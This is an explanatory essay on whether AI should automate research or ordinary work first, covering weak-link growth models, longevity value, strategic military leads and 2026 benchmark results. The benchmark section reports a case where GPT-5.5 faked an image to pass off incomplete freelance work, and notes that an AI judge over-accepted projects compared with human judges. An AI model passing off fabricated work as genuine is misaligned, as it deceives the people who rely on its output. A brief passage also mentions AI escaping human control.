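| Share of research tasks AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up, σ = 0.3 | Greatest possible speed-up, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 720 times | 10,000 times |

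With a σ of 0.5, automating half the tasks makes research four times as fast. Half the work disappears, which doubles the speed, and the laboratory can spend its whole budget on people for the other half, which doubles it again. Tadepalli's sixfold limit follows from the same formula with a σ of 0.61.

### The stages that take time

The second doubling is possible only if extra people speed up the remaining tasks, and some stages of research are slow for reasons other than a lack of people. To design a cancer drug, Benjamin Jones explains, researchers identify a harmful mutation, work out the structure and behaviour of the protein involved, look for a compound that disrupts it without too many side effects, and test the compound in cells, animals and people.

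Suppose developing a drug takes 12 years, five to find the compound and seven to test it. If AI found the compound instantly, the drug would still take seven years, so development would be only 1.7 times as fast. Hiring more doctors would not help much, because patients have to take the drug for long enough to show whether it works.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has already sped up one of the early steps. But Jones notes that researchers need to know more than the shape. Chemical changes inside the cell also affect how the protein behaves, and the tests in animals and people come later.

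Other fields have delays too. A plant breeder may get only one harvest a year, and an engineer studying how a battery ages in normal use has to wait for it to age. Some information comes only from using a product in the real world. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

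Greater intelligence could still make these stages more productive. If nine out of ten drugs fail in trials and AI chooses candidates so well that only five out of ten fail, the same number of trials produces five times as many drugs, although none of them arrives sooner. AI might also find an early sign in the blood that shows whether a drug is working. But researchers would first have to confirm the sign is reliable, which could require a long trial.

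Mathematics has none of these delays. AI proved major results in 2026 without any experiments, since a proof takes only reasoning and a computer can check it. Research on AI software falls in between, because it needs no patients or harvests but does need chips to run experiments. The size of the weak-link problem therefore varies widely between fields, and success in mathematics is weak evidence of how quickly AI could develop medicines.

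Even in fields that consist mostly of thinking, someone has to choose the questions. Charles Jones points out that computers can invert matrices (a standard calculation on tables of numbers) very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI might learn to make these choices well, so they are a weaker obstacle than a five-year clinical trial, which greater skill can't shorten to a week.

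### What past automation shows

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much weak links have mattered in the past. The figures here are from their version of 29 March 2026, which they describe as preliminary.

They had an AI research tool list at least 100 essential tasks for the private economy and five industries, choosing tasks that people did, or could have done, throughout the period. The tool then estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

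Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official figures for output, labour and capital to calculate how much faster machines had improved than people. The gap was at least 3.6 percentage points a year for American business as a whole and at least 9.5 in the computer industry. People hardly improved at all. The economists suggest, for example, that a graduate today would probably not be much better at inverting a matrix without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

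They then imagined that machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks. In that case, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become much better at the tasks they already did in 1950, but people would still have done the other two-thirds of tasks at nearly the same speed.

These results depend heavily on the AI tool's estimates. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The choice of σ matters less. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the minimum loss of growth from 87% to 57%.

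### Two forecasts

Jones and Tonetti built a model in which ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They first ran it with figures for American business as a whole, treating AI as a continuation of past automation. They then ran it with figures for the computer industry, assuming that machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have.

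| | AI continues past automation | Every industry becomes like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person, at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| Strength of the loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long-run result | 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |

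The long-run results assume that machines eventually do nearly everything. If people always had to do 3% of tasks, growth would end up at about 0.5% a year in both cases, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. But in the first case, this requirement makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

Weak links therefore delay rapid growth in this model without necessarily preventing it. In the first case, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%, even though growth eventually reaches 19% a year. In the second, the loop is twice as strong as an explosion requires, but the explosion still takes about 40 years because people have to finish handing over their tasks first.

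The strength of the loop is roughly

(people's yearly improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

For the economy as a whole, this is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7) ÷ 3%, or just under 1. If machines took over 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7%, the loop would reach the threshold. Nobody can measure automation that precisely, so we can't really tell from the model whether growth would explode in the first case.

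The forecasts have also changed between versions. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti forecast that incomes in 2060 would be 19% higher than they would otherwise be, but in March they lowered this to 13%. In the slides from Jones's talk in May, growth in the computer-like case reaches 13%, up from 9.6% in the March version. Growth in the slow case barely changed, reaching 2.6% instead of 2.5%.

### Whether AI could clear the weak links quickly

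The formula from Aghion and colleagues shows why the reply to the objection by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues depends on how fast AI takes over new tasks. If machines supply as much as anyone wants of every task they can do, only the human tasks limit output. The next table shows how fast that limit rises in that case.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Time to halve the human tasks | Yearly rise in the limit, σ = 0.3 | Yearly rise in the limit, σ = 0.5 |
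|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 3% | 4% |
| 4% | 17 years | 6% | 9% |
| 10% | 7 years | 16% | 23% |
| 50% | 1 year | 169% | 300% |

The pace of automation matters more than the exact value of σ. At the historical pace of about 2%, weak links keep growth close to what people are used to, but at 10%, growth could be faster than any large economy has ever had. Even if σ were 0, so that no task could replace any other, halving the number of tasks people do would double the limit on output, because twice as many people could work on each remaining task.

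Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes the same argument. Jones and Tonetti name several tasks that people seem likely to do for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, the weak links would be energy and other physical inputs rather than human labour.

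The arithmetic behind this reply is sound, but the evidence for the date is weak. Bayesian Investor relies mainly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and assumes the trend will extend to physical work. METR's tests are mostly software tasks, which a computer can attempt thousands of times without breaking anything.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the use of past data. Jones and Tonetti base their model's numbers on more than 40 years of history, so the model in effect assumes that AI will resemble earlier machines. Coey thinks the last three to five years contain important new information that a long average hides. AI may change how research works, for example by helping scientists combine earlier discoveries. In software, it is also starting to resemble a new kind of worker that companies can add more of by spending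 money.

The model also has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. Coey expects companies to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. This is plausible because a task that limits output becomes expensive, so whoever automates it can earn a great deal. But companies had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, so the historical pace of 2% a year already reflects research aimed at weak links. A general system that learns many tasks without a separate invention for each could be new.

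Coey was replying to the January version. The March version partly answers the criticism with its computer-like case, in which automation runs more than twice as fast as in the past, but that pace is still based on an earlier technology. Coey also concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and does not offer one.

The economists' side has some historical support. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all changed how people lived and worked, yet American growth stayed at about 2% a year. Jones thinks these inventions may have kept growth from slowing. He also recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one part of their job. However, none of these technologies could do most of the tasks in an economy, so they are weak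 evidence about a technology that could.

### Research compared with ordinary work

Weak links, the tasks that stay slow, reduce the value of partly automating either research or ordinary work, but they affect research at two stages. Some slow the discovery of new ideas, and others limit how much those ideas raise output. Benjamin Jones warns of such "double bottlenecks".

The second limit can be severe. Machines and other capital earned 42% of American business income in 2023. If σ is 0.3, the formula for infinite software implies that making machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do would raise output by only about 26%. A burst of research that improved existing machines would soon reach this limit, even if AI did all of it. Ordinary automation removes weak links directly, because each task machines take over is one fewer for people to do.

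But someone has to invent the machines that take over those tasks. Jones and Tonetti's finding that most past growth depended on automating new tasks is therefore also evidence that research matters, provided the research leads to machines that can do more kinds of work. Their model can't show whether automating production or automating research matters more, because it uses a single process for both.

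The objection applies least to the software loop, in which most tasks take place on a computer and each improvement makes AI itself better. It applies more to the idea that automating science in general would quickly raise output. If the software loop produced AI that could design robots for the remaining human jobs, the second limit would start to disappear, but the first might remain, because a robot that rewires old houses needs testing in many old houses.

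## Value outside GDP, strategic power and the order of automation

Weak links limit how much new ideas can raise output, but people want more from research than higher output. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, counts what people produce for sale and what governments provide. If a cheap pill gave everyone ten more healthy years, GDP would include the price of the pill and whatever people produced by working longer, but not the value to them of the extra years of life.

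### What a longer life is worth

Economists estimate the value of a life from the risks people accept. Suppose workers want an extra $1,150 a year to do a job with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing them. Ten thousand of these workers would together receive an extra $11.5 million a year, and on average one of them would die from the job. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, used this figure for the average American adult under 65 and calculated what people would pay for medical progress, given their choices about work, spending and leisure.

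In their model, a 40-year-old would pay about $334,000 for a treatment that slowed ageing enough to add one year of life. If the extra year came without better health, it would be worth only about $200,000 to $230,000. Across all Americans, including those not yet born, slower ageing that added one year would be worth $37.6 trillion, and ten years $367 trillion. At 2% interest, the ten-year gain equals $7.2 trillion a year, or a third of American GDP in 2019.

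Slower ageing would probably add much less to output than the extra life is worth. Fitt Insider (2026) reports an estimate that slowing ageing by one year would add $408 billion a year to American GDP, a little over 1%. *International Gains to Achieving Healthy Longevity* (2023) values an extra year of life from slower ageing at 4% to 5% of GDP a year in a range of countries. The two estimates use different methods, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to the difference.

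The history of medicine shows that income can be a misleading measure of value. In *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2006) found that a 1% rise in life expectancy increased a country's population by about 1.5% but its total output by much less. They found no evidence that longer lives had significantly raised growth in income per person. In *Disease and Development Revisited*, Bloom, Canning and Fink replied that this result assumed a country's initial health and income had no effect on its later growth. Without that assumption, better health seemed to have raised incomes. Whoever is right, hundreds of millions of people lived longer, a benefit that income does not measure.

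Ideas for slowing ageing may get harder to find, but each one could remain just as valuable. Scott and colleagues estimate that a second ten-year gain, in 2050, would be worth $370 trillion, slightly more than the first, because more people would be alive at the ages when slower ageing helps most.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed value of a statistical life, and they measure what a discovery would be worth, not how likely AI is to make it. Ordinary work can also save lives without adding much to GDP. For example, AI nurses and doctors could bring existing treatments to people who now lack them.

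Counting health gains strengthens the case for research most if economic growth stays near its usual rate. Ten extra years of life are worth a third of output each year. Output takes about 15 years to grow by that much at 2% a year, but just over one year at 30%. If automating ordinary work made growth explosive, the extra output would soon be worth more than even a large medical advance, although richer people would also pay more for longer lives.

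### A decisive lead in an ordinary economy

Some people who stress automating research care less about total value than about who gains power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a country with these copies could pull far ahead of its rivals.

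That country might then develop a cyberweapon that could destroy a rival's power grid, sensors that could find nuclear submarines, or a defence that could stop nuclear missiles. The sensors and the missile defence would be especially dangerous because they could leave a rival unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting dominance a "strategic monopoly".

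Research on such weapons could be a tiny part of the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $120 billion, enough to build three or four data centres like the one Amazon built for Anthropic.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo gives several reasons why power might shift before growth speeds up. An AI system that cost $10,000 for each hour of thought would be too expensive for accounting, but a government might pay that for military strategy. Rival powers might also keep their best technology secret instead of selling it. Raising world output means designing products and building factories, which can take longer than a war. Kokotajlo is mainly worried about AI that escapes human control, but the same reasons apply to a state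 or company that controls its AI.

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world economic growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. But disease and local allies contributed heavily to the conquests in the Americas, so they are weaker evidence about technology than they first appear. Kokotajlo also warns against relying too much on the comparison.

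*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a company with a temporary lead in AI could also use it to buy up rare minerals or the best sites for power stations before others realised how valuable they were.

### Power from factories

The main objection is that military power depends on how much a country can make. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that governments control an unusually large share of nuclear weapons production, whereas most military technology comes from ordinary industry, with some secret knowledge added in the last few steps. Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that mass production for commercial markets increasingly determines military strength, and that the United States has fallen far behind China in robots, drones and other critical industries.

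*American Affairs* cites an official estimate that the United States could build only 100,000 drones a year. Even a brilliant new design would not raise that number until someone built more factories. The American government's 2026 defence strategy treats production capacity and manufacturing speed as central to deterring enemies, according to *How to Supercharge the US Military's Arsenal* (2026).

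Even the Manhattan Project partly supports this objection, because it spent most of its money on plants that made uranium and plutonium, not on designing the bomb.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up militarily with the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, since large data centres are visible to satellites and spies or hackers can disrupt them.

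The value of a research lead therefore depends on the weapon. A country could use a new cyberweapon almost at once, but a missile defence might need thousands of interceptors. Suppose one country does research ten times as fast as its rival for a year. It ends the year nine years ahead in knowledge, but if its new weapon takes four years to build in large numbers, the rival has that long to steal the design, find a defence or attack the factories. The research also depends on chip factories.

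The argument from power is strongest for digital weapons and for a short period after the lead appears. Faster research could also help defenders. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that automating AI research could speed up work on both dangerous abilities and the defences against them, and could affect which come first.

### Which jobs AI would do first

These arguments assume that AI could take over research while people still did most other work. Erdil and Barnett doubted this in a 2025 piece for Epoch AI. They took a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged which needed only abstract reasoning, meaning work with language, logic or mathematics.

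| Abstract reasoning is enough (6 tasks) | Something more is needed (8 tasks) |
|---|---|
| Standardising drug doses and procedures | Handling toxic materials safely |
| Teaching medicine and laboratory methods | Evaluating the effects of drugs and microorganisms |
| Writing articles | Planning and directing studies of disease |
| Writing grant applications | Preparing and analysing tissue samples |
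| Advising health departments and industry | Developing new methods and instruments |
| Advising doctors and other researchers | Studying how the body works |
| | Investigating how diseases spread |
| | Using equipment such as electron microscopes |

Only one of the five most important tasks was in the first group. Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and many of those required physical presence or complicated computer use. They concluded that by the time AI could do all of this, it would already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs.

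The count is rough because it rests on their own judgement and weights minor and major tasks equally. But weighting the tasks by their importance scores lowers the first group's share only from 43% to 40%. If each task took an equal share of a laboratory's budget, then under the weak-link formula, unlimited AI help with those six tasks would make research two to three times as fast, which is a large gain but far from full automation.

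AI research is a much easier target than medicine, for several reasons:

- **It is digital.** AI researchers write code and run experiments on computers, so AI doesn't need hands to do their work.
- **It pays well.** If an AI system costs $100 an hour to run, it loses money replacing a $30-an-hour clerk but saves money replacing a $500-an-hour researcher.
- **It faces little regulation.** Nobody needs a licence to train a model, whereas many countries restrict who can practise medicine or law.
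- **It tolerates failure.** A researcher whose ideas fail 19 times out of 20 can still be very useful if tests are cheap. A surgeon with that record would be a disaster.

AI companies also know this work better than any other and have years of their own code and experiments to train on. These points make the count for medical scientists a poor guide to when the software loop could start, though they don't refute the count itself.

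### The forecast in late 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced one of the best tests of how well AI does ordinary work. The index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total (Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*). Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

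The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. By July 2026, the best score was about 16%, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The next table, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares this model with its predecessor.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% |
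| Business workflows | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| Scientific research on a computer | 52.6% | 74.6% |
| Controlling robots in simulation | 27.6% | 64.9% |

A single new model improved greatly at research, ordinary remote work and simulated physical tasks, which makes a long gap between automating research and automating ordinary jobs look less likely. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't show whether AI is better at research than at office work.

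A success rate of 41.3% is still a long way from replacing freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike most jobs. Cost also matters, since the average project paid only about $600. In tests described in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an earlier model, Fable 5, could spend up to $150 on each project and succeeded on 15.8%, so each success cost up to $950. With the same limit and a success rate of 41.3%, each success would cost at most about $360.

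Someone also has to identify which projects succeeded. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, the AI accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

The effect on employment was also still small. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That is less than 0.1% of the about 160 million jobs in the United States, although companies may not report every cut that AI causes.

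Meanwhile, AI companies were using AI heavily in their own research. On a product page, Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as well suited to repeatedly measuring a system, changing it and checking the result, "without much pushing". Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's engineers, who reported a fourfold productivity gain, and from METR, which judged that AI was probably the main reason the company's progress had doubled in speed. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reported that AI could do all of its research without people.

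Erdil and Barnett expected waves of automation to disrupt labour markets before AI greatly accelerated research. By late 2026, AI had proved major mathematical results and seemed to be speeding up AI research, while most people's jobs had changed much less. This counts against their predicted order for the most digital kinds of research. Their forecast about *fully* automating research has not failed, because nobody has done that yet and laboratory science still depends on physical work.

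### When one system can do both

Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that Fable 5.2 writes, whether a customer wants help with bookkeeping or physics. If a future system could do all of both kinds of work, the order of automation would no longer matter much. The system's owners would have to decide how to divide a limited supply of chips between the two.

Companies would still tend to choose ordinary work, because others receive most of the benefit of their research. If an hour of the system's time earned a company $50 doing accounts and $20 doing research, a government would have to pay the company more than $30 per hour of research to change its choice. A government that feared a rival might pay far more for research on weapons.

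An additional hour of research would eventually be worth no more than an additional hour of accounting, because researchers would duplicate each other's work and new ideas would get harder to find.
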